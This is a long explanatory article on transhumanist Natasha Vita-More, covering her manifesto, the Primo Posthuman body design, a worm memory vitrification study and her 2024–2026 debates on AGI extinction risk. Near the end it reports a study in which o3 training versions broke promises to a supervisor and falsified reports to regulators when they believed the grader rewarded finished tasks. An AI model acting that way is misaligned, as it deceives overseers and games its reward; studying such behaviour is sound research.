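# Natasha Vita-More on artificial intelligence, human enhancement and merging with machines

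## Who Natasha Vita-More is and the ideas she starts from

Natasha Vita-More is an American designer, author and organiser, and an early figure in transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. She has argued for it since the early 1980s, first as an artist and later as the head of two transhumanist organisations and a university teacher. Artificial intelligence has been part of her work since the 1990s, mostly as something people could use to rebuild their bodies and minds. Recently she has also debated AI with people who expect advanced systems to kill everyone, including a former regular on the mailing list where she discussed these subjects in the 1990s.

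Her first training was in the arts. *CV Natasha Vita-More, PhD* (Vita-More, 2023) lists a fine-art degree from the University of Memphis, years of film and video work, and a cable television programme about the future, *TransCentury Update*. Her interest in longer lives came from an illness. She told Luke Robert Mason, host of the FUTURES Podcast, in the episode *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More* that she had nearly died in hospital and afterwards studied everything she could find on life-extension technology.

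Vita-More became known for *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (1983). An old *Transhumanist FAQ* dates a companion piece, her Transhumanist Arts Statement, to 1982, but her own history of the movement, *Transhuman and Transhumanism*, dates both to 1983. Most of the manifesto now online is her fourth version, from 2020, which contains the passages on AI, including a proposed AI prosthesis for the brain. The original statement appears at the end. It is a short first-person declaration ("I am the architect of my existence") about longevity, reason and self-chosen change, and it does not mention AI. She marks it as revised in 1998, so some of its wording may date from after 1983.

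Vita-More has led two transhumanist organisations, the Extropy Institute and Humanity+, though sources disagree on some of the dates. Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell formed the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the institute's *Next Steps* (2006); it was the first transhumanist non-profit. Vita-More was its president in the early 2000s. Her CV gives her term as 2002 to 2005 in one list and 2002 to 2006 in another, while Rhizome's *Natasha Vita-More*, her profile on a digital-art site, gives 2000 to 2005. Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* dates the institute's closure to 2004, but Vita-More announced it in May 2006, in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*. Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, took over much of the institute's role. She chaired it from 2011 to 2018 and was its executive director until August 2024, when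 she became its honorary president, or "President Emeritus".

Vita-More earned a doctorate from the University of Plymouth in 2012 on what she calls life expansion, which means both lengthening a person's life and widening the range of matter, biological or not, in which the person can exist. She taught at the University of Advancing Technology from 2013 to 2020. She and Max More edited *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology with chapters on advanced AI as well as on the body. Her laboratory work was on memory in roundworms that researchers had cooled to a glass-like state and revived. Her links to AI research are through organising and writing. She directed outreach for a 2008 conference on general AI in Memphis, and she has written chapters and columns about what such AI could do for people.

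### Transhuman, posthuman, cyborg

More supplied the philosophy. In a 1990 essay he defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he suggests reading the word in two ways. Read as "trans-humanism", it continues Enlightenment humanism, with its trust in reason and in human effort over the supernatural. Read as "transhuman-ism", it adds that education and culture are not enough, and that human nature is a stage people can redesign. He also writes that nothing in the philosophy makes progress inevitable or the future safe. A transhumanist can therefore expect advanced AI to go badly, and at least one list member, who wrote as den Otter, did in the 1990s. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, names den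 Otter, Vita-More and More among its 22 authors.

Vita-More uses "transhuman" to mean someone in an evolutionary transition from human to posthuman, a definition she gave in a June 1999 post, *Re: Ancestral Extropians?*. Posthumans, she wrote, would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and would think far better than any present human. In the same post she distinguished this idea from the biologist Julian Huxley's older "transhumanism", in which man transcends himself while remaining man. In the 2020 manifesto she ties the posthuman more closely to general AI and to uploading, the running of a mind as software.

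Vita-More uses "evolution" to mean changes that living people choose and technology makes possible, while biologists use it to mean change in inherited traits over generations. The two meanings can be confused. On the FUTURES Podcast, she said that humans had not evolved for over 200,000 years, and More corrected her, saying that they had, though not in massive ways.

Vita-More often uses the cyborg as an example of how not to think about human enhancement. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the idea in 1960 as a way of adapting people to space, something like a built-in space suit. On the podcast she dismissed it as "just adding machines to the body". In the manifesto she argues that writers on the cyborg treat the joining of human and machine as an endpoint, whereas the transhuman keeps changing, and that they have little to offer on living longer, which she sees as the purpose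 of enhancement. "Simply adding gadgetry to our bodies will not make us modern or evolved," she writes. More has no objection to the term itself, but he thinks film has tied it to the image of a being that someone else programs, and he wants people to choose who they become.

Vita-More's transhuman also has devices and prosthetics, so hardware cannot be what separates the two. The remaining difference is purpose, meaning whether an addition lengthens a person's life and whether it leaves them better able to understand and direct that life. This test is usable but demanding, because a brain implant would not pass merely by working.

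### Morphological freedom

Vita-More thinks such changes should be decided under morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body and mind, with an equal right to refuse. More thinks he first used the term in a talk at an Extropy conference, and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg later developed the idea. It covers changes that make a person different without making them better. When Mason raised the case of Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna that lets him hear colour, More replied that the idea was "very inclusive" and also covered changes of gender. More would rule out modifications that make someone a danger to others, and he found the case of blind parents who want a blind child "tricky". Vita-More compared radical changes with gender transition, where people go through psychological assessment first, and expected a new branch of psychology to develop around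 altered identities.

She puts great weight on the right to refuse enhancement. She complained to Mason that press coverage since the 1980s had missed that a person has a right "never to be forced to enhance". More's example is a government that orders everyone to take an intelligence upgrade because cleverer citizens pay more tax.

That protects people from the state but does much less to protect them from ordinary pressure. More himself expected some people to stay unmodified, much as the Amish limit their use of technology, and granted that they "may have a hard time communicating with us". If the good jobs and the public arguments all moved to a level that unenhanced people could not follow, their right to refuse would become hard to use, even though nobody had coerced them.

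Mason also pressed Vita-More on the complaint, which she had heard since the 1990s, that transhumanism is selfish. Why should her life be worth prolonging when the old are supposed to make way for the young? She said she had struggled to answer this for years until she listened to a flight attendant's safety talk. Passengers are told to put on their own oxygen masks before they help the person in the next seat, and she argued that people must likewise improve their own knowledge, judgement and humaneness before they can help others.

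The comparison works against the crude version of the charge, since looking after oneself need not come at anyone's expense. But a mask takes seconds to put on, every seat has one, and a passenger without one soon cannot help anybody, whereas people with ordinary lifespans can still help each other. The analogy also doesn't address the point about making way for the young, which is that older people might hold on to jobs, power and resources for centuries. To answer that, she would need to argue that longer lives add more than they take up. More made an argument of that kind about a different fear on the mailing list in 1999, saying that more capable minds are more people to trade with and that their gain is not someone else's loss.

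Vita-More told Mason that the idea that enhancement will split humanity into haves and have-nots is "ridiculous", because competition drives prices down. She pointed out that only the rich once had smartphones, and now nearly everyone does. More added that rich early buyers pay for the risky first versions, and that the wait before everyone else gets a product is shrinking.

Phones are a favourable example because they are mass-produced and a buyer needs no surgeon. Some enhancements, especially software, might be similar, but a treatment that requires an operation and years of monitoring might stay expensive for a long time. The wait also matters more than it did with phones, because someone who gets a sharper mind ten years early can use those years to secure a lead that a later price cut will not undo. More opposes any positive right to treatment because he fears it would let governments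 decide which modifications people may have. His version therefore gives poorer people a forecast about prices but no guarantee of treatment. Vita-More's 2020 manifesto puts more emphasis on equity, and she writes there that most transhumanists now favour "technoprogressive" politics, but she does not say who would pay.

### The proactionary principle

The transhumanist movement's rule for judging new technology, the proactionary principle, came out of a dispute over biotechnology. Vita-More chaired the Vital Progress Summit, which transhumanists held in 2004 to answer *Beyond Therapy*, a report from the US President's bioethics council. Max More then wrote up the result in *The Proactionary Principle* as a rival to the precautionary principle, which in its stricter forms holds back a new activity until its backers have shown it is safe. More starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate.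 Anyone who proposes a restriction must rely on the available science, not popular perception, and count "the costs of the restrictions themselves, and those of opportunities foregone", as Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) quoted the early wording. In the manifesto, Vita-More describes this as placing the burden of proof on all sides.

The proactionary principle is less permissive than it may sound. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* gives immediate threats priority over distant ones, more certain threats priority over less certain ones, and irreversible threats priority over temporary ones. It also calls for decision makers to set a date for reviewing each decision. These priorities conflict when applied to a feared AI catastrophe, because extinction is irreversible but people dispute how likely it is and when it would happen. Two people could apply More's rule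 honestly and still disagree about whether to build the AI.

### Talking about superintelligence in the 1990s

Four terms recur in that dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across most tasks people can do, whereas a narrow system handles one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Vita-More tends to describe AGI as an aid. On the podcast, she said she expected it to augment human thinking and even help people become kinder. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An AGI as capable as a competent professional would not be a superintelligence, but it might help design its successors, so superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

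Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or at least nothing disastrous to people. It is hard because nobody can write down everything they want, and a very capable system with slightly wrong aims could do great damage in pursuing them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition excludes a war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild, as well as ageing, which kills individuals without ending humanity.

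Vita-More was arguing about most of this more than twenty-five years ago on the Extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute started in 1991. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports that the list's archive contains about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) names her, More, Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the list's most active and influential members in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In September 1998, members spent two weeks discussing the "singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea that smarter-than-human minds would soon end the human era. Hanson (1998) edited the exchange in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

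She had already stated her own position by then. That July, another member had proposed that people form a symbiosis with superintelligences to avoid being left behind, and had wondered whether the joint system would find its human part worth keeping. Vita-More (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, wrote that she could not imagine serving coffee to a superintelligence like a "fast minded dog". She would rather its mind worked symbiotically with hers, but she did not address whether the joint system would keep her. She also warned that societies had fallen because they lacked good strategies for dealing with the possible outcomes of their technologies.

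A year later the list split over whether better humans or independent AI should come first. Den Otter thought a superintelligence would have no reason to keep people around, and called building one in the hope that it would be kind "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky (July 1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, answered that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the singularity. More (1999), in the same thread, rejected den Otter's premise that minds must compete for a fixed stock of goods, but shared his preference for augmenting people. He wrote that he wanted to "*become* something better" rather than be superseded by it.

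Yudkowsky was then trying to speed AI up. In a message from that March, quoted in den Otter's *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and self-improving AI around 2020. He thought uploading would come too late to help, so he wanted AI as soon as possible. In *Re: IA vs. AI* (August 1999), Yudkowsky agreed with much of den Otter's picture of a mind that would need no peers and might feel no loyalty to its makers. He did not think it his place to care whether such minds replaced people or uploaded them, because he believed they would know better than he did what was right. He has since reversed his position, and when the four met online to debate AI in January 2026, he was the one who said that building a superintelligence would kill everyone.

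## AI and uploading in her plans for an enhanced human, 1990s to 2010s

While the Extropians argued about superintelligence, Vita-More was designing Primo Posthuman, a whole-body prosthetic that a person could live in and keep upgrading. It was a concept design, and she never built it. She dated it to 1996 on the FUTURES Podcast, as does the reference list of an online course, Transhumanist Studies' *Human 2.0*, but her doctoral thesis, *Life Expansion* (2012), gives 1997. The first version was a website with a picture of her naked body, where visitors could click on the brain, skin or organs to see what would replace them.

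### Primo Posthuman, part by part

*Radical body design “Primo Posthuman”* (2002), the specification on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, reads like a car brochure, offering service calls as far out as the asteroid belt and a guarantee against genetic defects. It names a design team of twelve, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas, though Vita-More later credited ten of them only with advice. In *Do You Have the Human V.2.0 Upgrade?*, the artist Ryan Griffis felt he had to warn readers that the project was not satire.

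Its most ambitious part is the meta-brain, an artificial layer of cortex with nanobots, machines small enough to work among cells, throughout it. The meta-brain would have 100 quadrillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, compared with 100 trillion in a biological brain, and its optical neurons would work a million times faster. Its memory would correct its own errors and replay past events, and detectors would catch contradictions. A protected link would connect it to the internet.

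| Part | What the design specifies | Nearest working counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-brain | Extra cortex, error-corrected memory, internet link | Implants that let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech; no added cortex |
| Eyes | Infrared and ultraviolet vision, information overlays through retinal implants, views from remote cameras | Retinal implants that restore partial sight; overlays in glasses |
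| Nose | Polymer chemical sensors with pattern recognition | Electronic noses, as separate instruments |
| Ears | Wider frequency range, noise filtering, software agents that handle messages | Cochlear implants and hearing aids that filter noise |
| Skin | Changeable colour and texture, biosensors, a display for words and pictures | Engineered skin grafts and wearable sensors; no complete replacement |
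| Spine | 60 billion cell-sized communication devices, an optical-fibre backbone, diamond reinforcement | Electrical stimulators that help some people with spinal injuries; no network of cell-sized devices |
| Heart | A turbine pushing blood five times faster than a human heart, plus an oxygen reserve | Continuous-flow pumps and a few total artificial hearts |

Engineers have come closest to her design with the heart. Primo's turbine was meant to end "unfashionable pulses", and many patients with continuous-flow pumps have no pulse that a doctor can feel. But they have the pump because their own heart is failing, and nobody would trade a healthy heart for one. Most of the devices in the right-hand column likewise restore part of a lost function, whereas Primo was meant to outperform a healthy body.

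The parts of her design that don't exist at all mostly depend on building machines atom by atom. Someone did work out the numbers. Dividing a 60-litre body into cubes a tenth of a millimetre across gives 60 billion cubes, which matches the number of communication devices in the spine, and the stated 60 watts leaves each device a billionth of a watt. The calculations don't cover how to make the devices. Freitas, in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, hoped for medical nanorobots "perhaps during the 2020s", but doctors in 2026 have none. The laboratory result he could point to was from 2003, when a group in Osaka used purely mechanical force to break and remake the bond of a single silicon atom.

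In the 2002 design, AI designs the artificial cortex, guides the spinal communication network, and runs the agents that send and receive audio messages. In each case it works for the owner, and the brochure does not provide for an AI that makes a serious mistake or pursues other goals. The security protocol protects the internet link from intruders, but it would not address a fault in the networked AI that directs the owner's nerves.

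### What she wrote and said about AI, 2006 to 2013

A few years later, Vita-More (2006) described AI as a rival to the human brain. *Strategic Sustainable Brain* presents the brain as a company with a mission statement and a market position. Its competitors include superintelligence and "friendly artificial intelligences", and new firms are drawing business away from it. She wrote that superintelligence was not yet a threat, but that people would soon have to keep up with it. The company plans to adopt Primo's memory backup, error-corrected replay and guarded network link.

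The company is a joke, but Vita-More wanted it to persuade people that the brain needs protecting. The upgrades could well help someone whose memory is failing, but she doesn't explain how they would let a brain keep up with a competitor that engineers can copy and speed up. Better recall seems unlikely to be enough.

In 2008 Vita-More presented "The Law of Intended Consequences: Designing Possible Futures" in Memphis at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Her paper was part of the *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*, whose organisers wanted discussion of AGI's effects to take account of the technical work. The workshop's page has her contribution only as a video. Her title reverses the phrase "the law of unintended consequences", which suggests the designer's view that people can choose a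 future and work towards it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", on the same programme, argued that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if nobody had intended it. Vita-More traces the origins of her current Human+ AI Project to her 2008 paper.

By 2010, when Vita-More spoke at the Humanity+ Summit at Harvard, she had paused work on Primo. It needed nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to come together, and she told the audience, "We don't have that yet." She talked instead about staying alive and about a more ordinary kind of brain plasticity, meaning how people acquire, check and question knowledge. She discussed AI only in connection with the singularity, which she thought might arrive as one event or as a series of surges, and she said nobody knew what it would be.

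She returned to the larger ambition in "Life Expansion Media", her chapter in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). She counts AGI and whole brain emulation, along with genetic engineering and nanomedicine, among the "media" of life expansion, the materials from which people might build longer lives outside biology. A revised diagram labels Primo a "Whole body nano/AGI prosthetic" and includes a label for an upload. She draws on the philosopher Andy Clark's view that human thinking already extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools. She asks, "Could there be a prosthetic you?" and suggests that an upload might be a prosthesis for the whole person.

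Clark's view supports adding to a mind much better than it supports replacing one. A man who gets an artificial leg is still there to use it, but an upload replaces the whole person, so one first has to show that the person survived the transfer. The chapter defines personal continuity as a process of "continuing and changing over time", which could cover an upload but doesn't settle whether one qualifies.

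### AGI as an aid to empathy

Vita-More made her most hopeful claim about AGI on the podcast, which was probably recorded in about 2018, since she speaks as Humanity+'s executive director and discusses her plans for the job. She said AGI would augment people's thinking and "help us carve new neural pathways", making them kinder, more humane and more empathic. She also expected it to help with depression, stress and trauma. The idea had already appeared in her designs. The 2002 brochure offered "turbocharged optimism" in place of envy and depression, and the later diagram has a label for "transhumanized empathy", but neither identifies a component that would produce these traits.

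"New neural pathways" is too vague to explain how this would work, because all learning, including learning to lie, changes connections in the brain. She did not say whether the AGI would work through an implant, a drug or a conversation. Max More came closer to an explanation a moment later. Drawing on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, he said that people have few pathways from the cortex down to the emotional regions, so they often don't know why they are in a mood or what is driving them. Extra connections might give them better access to their emotions.

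That could improve self-knowledge and self-control without making anyone kinder. Someone who can see his own fear and calm it at will may use the skill to comfort a frightened child, or to stay composed while he cheats a customer. To conclude that More's extra connections would make people kinder, Vita-More would need a reason to think that cruelty comes mostly from confusion about one's own feelings, and some cruelty plainly does not.

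Later in the same interview she asked, "Who's really going to be programming the AI?", and how it would integrate with people. Whoever programs an AI that can make its users more empathic could presumably also use it to make them more obedient or more loyal to a company. Morphological freedom would let a person refuse the treatment, but it would be less help to someone who had already accepted it, because the AI would have partly shaped their judgement of the result.

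### From one body to several

When More corrected her claim that humans had not evolved for 200,000 years, Vita-More replied that people are still the same species. But More was right, since adult milk-drinking and resistance to malaria both spread through human populations long after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Still, her argument for radical change does not depend on that premise. More wanted technology to speed up change simply because large biological changes would take hundreds of generations and he would not live to see them.

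She wants much more than a repaired body. She spoke of extending a person across biological, computational, chemical and virtual substrates (the media on which a mind might run), and of living "in numerous environments with numerous bodies and identities". As evidence that this is possible, she cited video games, whose players become so absorbed that they are "really in that game". The player's brain remains in their own body, so gaming shows that people can identify with another body but falls far short of showing that they can leave their own.

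Leaving the body would require whole-brain emulation, or uploading, which means copying a brain's structure and running it as software that behaves as the original brain did. The usual proposal has four steps.

1. **Preserve.** Technicians stabilise the brain with chemicals, cold or both before its fine structure decays.
2. **Scan.** They record every neuron and connection, for example by cutting the brain into extremely thin slices and imaging each one. Slicing destroys the brain.
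3. **Model.** Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and researchers give each cell and synapse equations for how it passes on signals and how experience changes it. A wiring diagram is not enough, since two synapses may look alike and differ in strength.
4. **Run.** A computer works the equations forward in time, while a robot or a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out actions.

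Vita-More told Mason that uploading was "great" but warned, "let's not upload too fast." She said it would need far more processing power and better programming tools, both of which are needed for the steps after the scan. On a crude estimate, 100 trillion synapses each passing ten signals a second produce a quadrillion events a second, and the largest computers already perform many more operations than that. Detailed models would need far more, but it is harder to know what to put in the equations. If processing power were the main obstacle, her warning would soon be out of date. It holds up better as a warning about the scan, because a person whose brain has been sliced for scanning cannot go back if the model turns out to be poor.

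### Would it be the same person?

Even a perfect model of a brain would leave open whether the upload is the same person. Suppose a scanner could copy a woman's brain without harming it. The copy would wake up with her memories, and both it and the original would be sure they were her. They can't both be the one person, since they are now in different places having different thoughts, and it is hard to see how destroying the original would make the copy any more her. One reply is that a person survives if the pattern in her brain continues, which would mean that she has survived twice. Another is that survival depends on the particular brain, so the upload is a new person with her memories.

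In her thesis, Vita-More imagines a woman who keeps an electronic diary of all her routines, likes and emotional responses, and asks how anyone could claim that the result was the same person. She looks for a test in Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions hidden players to work out who they are, and in ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. She leaves the question open, concluding that the methods for testing an upload are unknown. Neither looks promising as a test, because a good enough copy would pass any test of behaviour, and the dispute is about what counts as a good copy.

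In her thesis, Vita-More argues that an upload would need some kind of body, even if it looked nothing like a human one, because perception and thought depend on each other. She therefore rejects the picture of an upload as a mind floating free in cyberspace. She also objects to the assumption that uploads would threaten people, because it presupposes that they would lack empathy. But assuming they would have empathy needs just as much support, and she grants that nobody can judge the psychology of uploads until one exists.

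On the podcast she added that the many selves she wished for must not be "fractured", but she did not say what would hold them together. Two copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences, so they would have to keep exchanging memories, and a copy cut off for a year might come back as a stranger. Her idea of one person in several bodies depends on that exchange at least as much as on the original upload.

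### Cryonics and the worm experiment

Until uploading works, Vita-More said, "the best thing is cryonics", which means cooling a person after legal death to about −196 °C in the hope that later medicine can revive them. This fits her caution, because a preserved brain can be kept until better tools exist to repair or scan it. But cryonics also has large unsolved problems. In *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, Radomski and Vita-More (2026) list the toxicity of the protective chemicals, cracking from uneven cooling, and damage from lack of oxygen before the process begins. Researchers have transplanted a working rat kidney after cooling it to a glass-like state, but nobody has revived a whole human.

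Surgery gives some reason to expect memory to survive a pause in brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 paper, reports that these patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. Those memories must therefore lie in lasting structure rather than continuous activity. But surgical cooling is far milder than cryonics, and Vita-More wanted to test whether memory survives much lower temperatures.

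She chose *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, because it can both learn and survive freezing. Alcor, the cryonics organisation that More then ran, paid for the work. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) trained newly hatched worms by wiping benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, on the lids of their feeding dishes every hour for eight hours. Untrained worms got water on the lid. Worms exposed to a smell with food at this age are still drawn to it as adults.

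A day later the researchers vitrified some of the worms, using protective chemicals and very fast cooling to turn water into a glassy solid without ice crystals. These worms spent half an hour in liquid nitrogen, and nearly all survived. They froze others slowly and kept them at −80 °C for two weeks, and about a fifth of those survived. Once the worms were adults, the researchers put twenty at a time on the centre line of a plate marked from −6 to +6, with benzaldehyde at the positive end and water at the other. They recorded each worm's position four times in an hour and averaged the 80 values.

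The study had ten groups of at least 100 worms. Two groups were trained and then cooled, one by each method. The other eight were controls, included because cold or chemicals alone might have changed how worms respond to the smell. They were trained and untrained worms left alone, trained and untrained worms exposed to either method's protective chemicals without the cold, and untrained worms cooled by either method. Trained worms that had never been cooled averaged 4.23, and untrained ones 1.34. Across the study, trained worms scored roughly twice as high as untrained ones, cooled or not.

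The trained worms that were vitrified scored 0.72 lower than trained worms left alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). But that difference is about a quarter of the effect of training, and with some seventy plate tests across ten groups, the study could easily have missed a partial loss of memory. The slow-freezing result comes only from the minority of worms that survived. One sentence in the results reports no difference between trained and untrained worms after slow freezing, which contradicts the paper's other comparisons and looks like a wording error.

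Tran reports in *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory* that cold alone slows forgetting in worms. That can't account for the finding, because trained worms that stayed warm also remembered. Vita-More and Barranco could not tell whether the memory that survived cooling lay in altered synapses or in some chemical state. In *Extracellular vesicles aid in the transfer of long-term associative memory*, Bhar, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied a different smell memory and found that trained worms release tiny packets that can pass the learned response to untrained worms. At least one kind of worm memory may therefore depend on more than the connections between neurons.

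In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*, a 2015 article for a cryonics magazine, Vita-More called the result a breakthrough and, adapting Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, a small step for a worm but a "giant leap" for cryonics. She acknowledged that nobody had settled how a person's identity could survive, and she suggested the Alaskan wood frog and a cold-hardy caterpillar as possible next animals. In a more cautious assessment in 2026, Radomski and Vita-More called the result a proof of principle, and wrote that no independent group had replicated it and that it was not direct evidence about a brain with some 86 billion neurons.

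The study bears on only the first of the four steps in uploading. The researchers warmed the same worm and watched where it crawled, so they never had to find the memory or know how the worm stored it. Reading the memory would mean examining a worm that was still frozen and working out which smell it had learned. Copying it would mean building a second worm, or a program, that headed for the almond smell without any training.

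## AGI, extinction and alignment: her arguments from 2024 to 2026

Vita-More began her recent defence of AI with a 2024 statement about fear, written for the Beneficial AGI Summit, a conference in Panama City that drew 1,149 registrations, most of them online. She wrote that AI "arouses deep-rooted fears that touch each person on Earth" but could also help people understand terrible diseases, solve energy problems and limit climate change. She argued that fear had not stopped explorers from sailing unknown seas or astronauts from walking on the Moon, and she thought the summit might be the first group to get past "static fears" of AI.

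Sailors and astronauts mostly risked their own lives, whereas extinction would kill billions of people who had never agreed to the risk. But explorers' ships also brought smallpox and measles to the Americas, and those diseases killed a large part of a population that had no say in the voyages. The Moon landings suggest a better rule, which is to let volunteers accept a serious danger to themselves but take precautions against even a remote danger to everyone else. NASA quarantined the first crews to return because some scientists worried that they might carry lunar microbes back to Earth, though few thought it likely.

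Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a network of futurists, also wrote a statement for the summit. He wanted the best minds to manage the move to AGI, because managing it badly could produce an AI "beyond our control". So a person could attend the summit and share Vita-More's hopes while still thinking that the fear of AGI had a real basis.

### The discussion of 9 January 2026

Two years later Vita-More put her case to Yudkowsky directly in an unmoderated online discussion, hosted by Humanity+, that also included More and Sandberg. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) described an unscripted conversation among four longtime friends that was not meant to reach a consensus. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss introduced the discussion, which followed several short commentaries, including Vita-More's interview of Ray Kurzweil. Humanity+ released an edited recording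 later that month.

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and he wanted a worldwide halt. More replied that everyone alive is already dying of ageing, which AGI might help to cure, and that enforcing a ban could require an authoritarian world government. Sandberg took the danger seriously but thought several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough. Vita-More proposed "cognitive co-evolution", in which people learn to judge, adopt and adapt to AI as it becomes more capable. She was also sympathetic to merging with AI.

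### "Everyone dies"

The words "everyone dies" come from the title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vita-More called the claim absolutist because it allows no other scenario. On the website of her Human+ AI Project, a programme of discussions about AI and human enhancement, she writes that the metaphors behind the claim "collapse possibility into inevitability".

The title is conditional, though. Yudkowsky sees other scenarios, but in nearly all of them nobody builds the machine. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, Vita-More asked him what should happen if someone built AI despite an agreement. He imagined North Korea breaking a treaty, and the United States and China bombing its data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg thought treaties have more force than people expect, but he pointed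 out that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, so inspectors would find it harder to spot than uranium enrichment.

Yudkowsky rules out a good outcome once someone has built a superintelligence by opaque methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a language model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims directly. He calls the model a black box because they cannot reliably tell from those numbers what it will try to do in a new situation. More asked whether the danger was specific to current language models, and why AIs with different designs and training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would lead to much the same problems.

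That answer is better than it may sound, because AIs would not need the same aims to behave in the same way. The self-protection and resource-gathering that Omohundro described in 2008 would serve nearly any aim. But it takes several more steps to get from there to everyone's death:

- training leaves the AI with aims that do not include people's welfare;
- the AI becomes capable enough to defeat everybody;
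- it gains more by removing people than by trading with them or leaving them alone;
- every attempt to stop it fails.

Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the overall risk at about 41%. That person would accept most of Yudkowsky's argument but could still object to his title.

Many people who work on AI safety give odds of this kind. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 of the leaders and researchers attending estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and included futures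 in which people survive but lose control. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

Vita-More is therefore right that Yudkowsky is unusually certain, but she would need a different argument to show that the risk is small. A one-in-four chance of losing the future would justify great caution.

More's argument about ageing also depends on the size of the risk. Ageing kills very roughly 40 million people a year. If AGI could end ageing immediately, a ten-year delay would lead to some 400 million deaths, or about 5% of everyone now alive. But if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than five percentage points, it would still save more people alive today than it killed, even without counting future generations. So the dispute depends largely on whether researchers would use the ten years to make AI safer. More could reasonably doubt that, since a ban might hold back careful developers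 while reckless ones kept working in secret.

### Paperclips, black boxes and feedback

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses everything within reach, including people, as raw material. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each think they may have invented it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous. Vita-More considers it and the black box a weak basis for a prediction. She thinks both images assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback, oversight and redesign that shape real systems.

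Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as an AI with one goal would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars.

His reply addresses the complaint about rigid goals but not the one about feedback. If developers reward an AI for treating people well and correct it when it does not, some of its thousand goals might favour people. But an AI whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose only goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring is right.

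Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training, from different stages of reinforcement learning. In this process, an automatic grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finished tasks however they were achieved, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding job.

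| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions again generally sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leaders, although the trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

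Vita-More could point to the 9%. The late version nearly always kept its word when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so feedback clearly had a strong effect. But it was also the more adaptable of the two versions, and its honesty depended on what it thought would score well with the grader. That is a poor basis for trust once nobody can check the work, as will often be the case with an AI far more capable than its supervisors.

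The experiment does not fully support Yudkowsky's conclusion either. It tested unfinished versions of a 2025 model, safety training might have changed the result, and breaking a promise about an editing tool does not show that an AI would kill everyone. But the result does mean that if Vita-More cites feedback as a safeguard, she needs to explain how the people giving it would know what the AI had learned.

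### "We're not aligned"

Vita-More's third argument is that alignment will never happen. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," she told the others, according to Mindplex. "We're not aligned."

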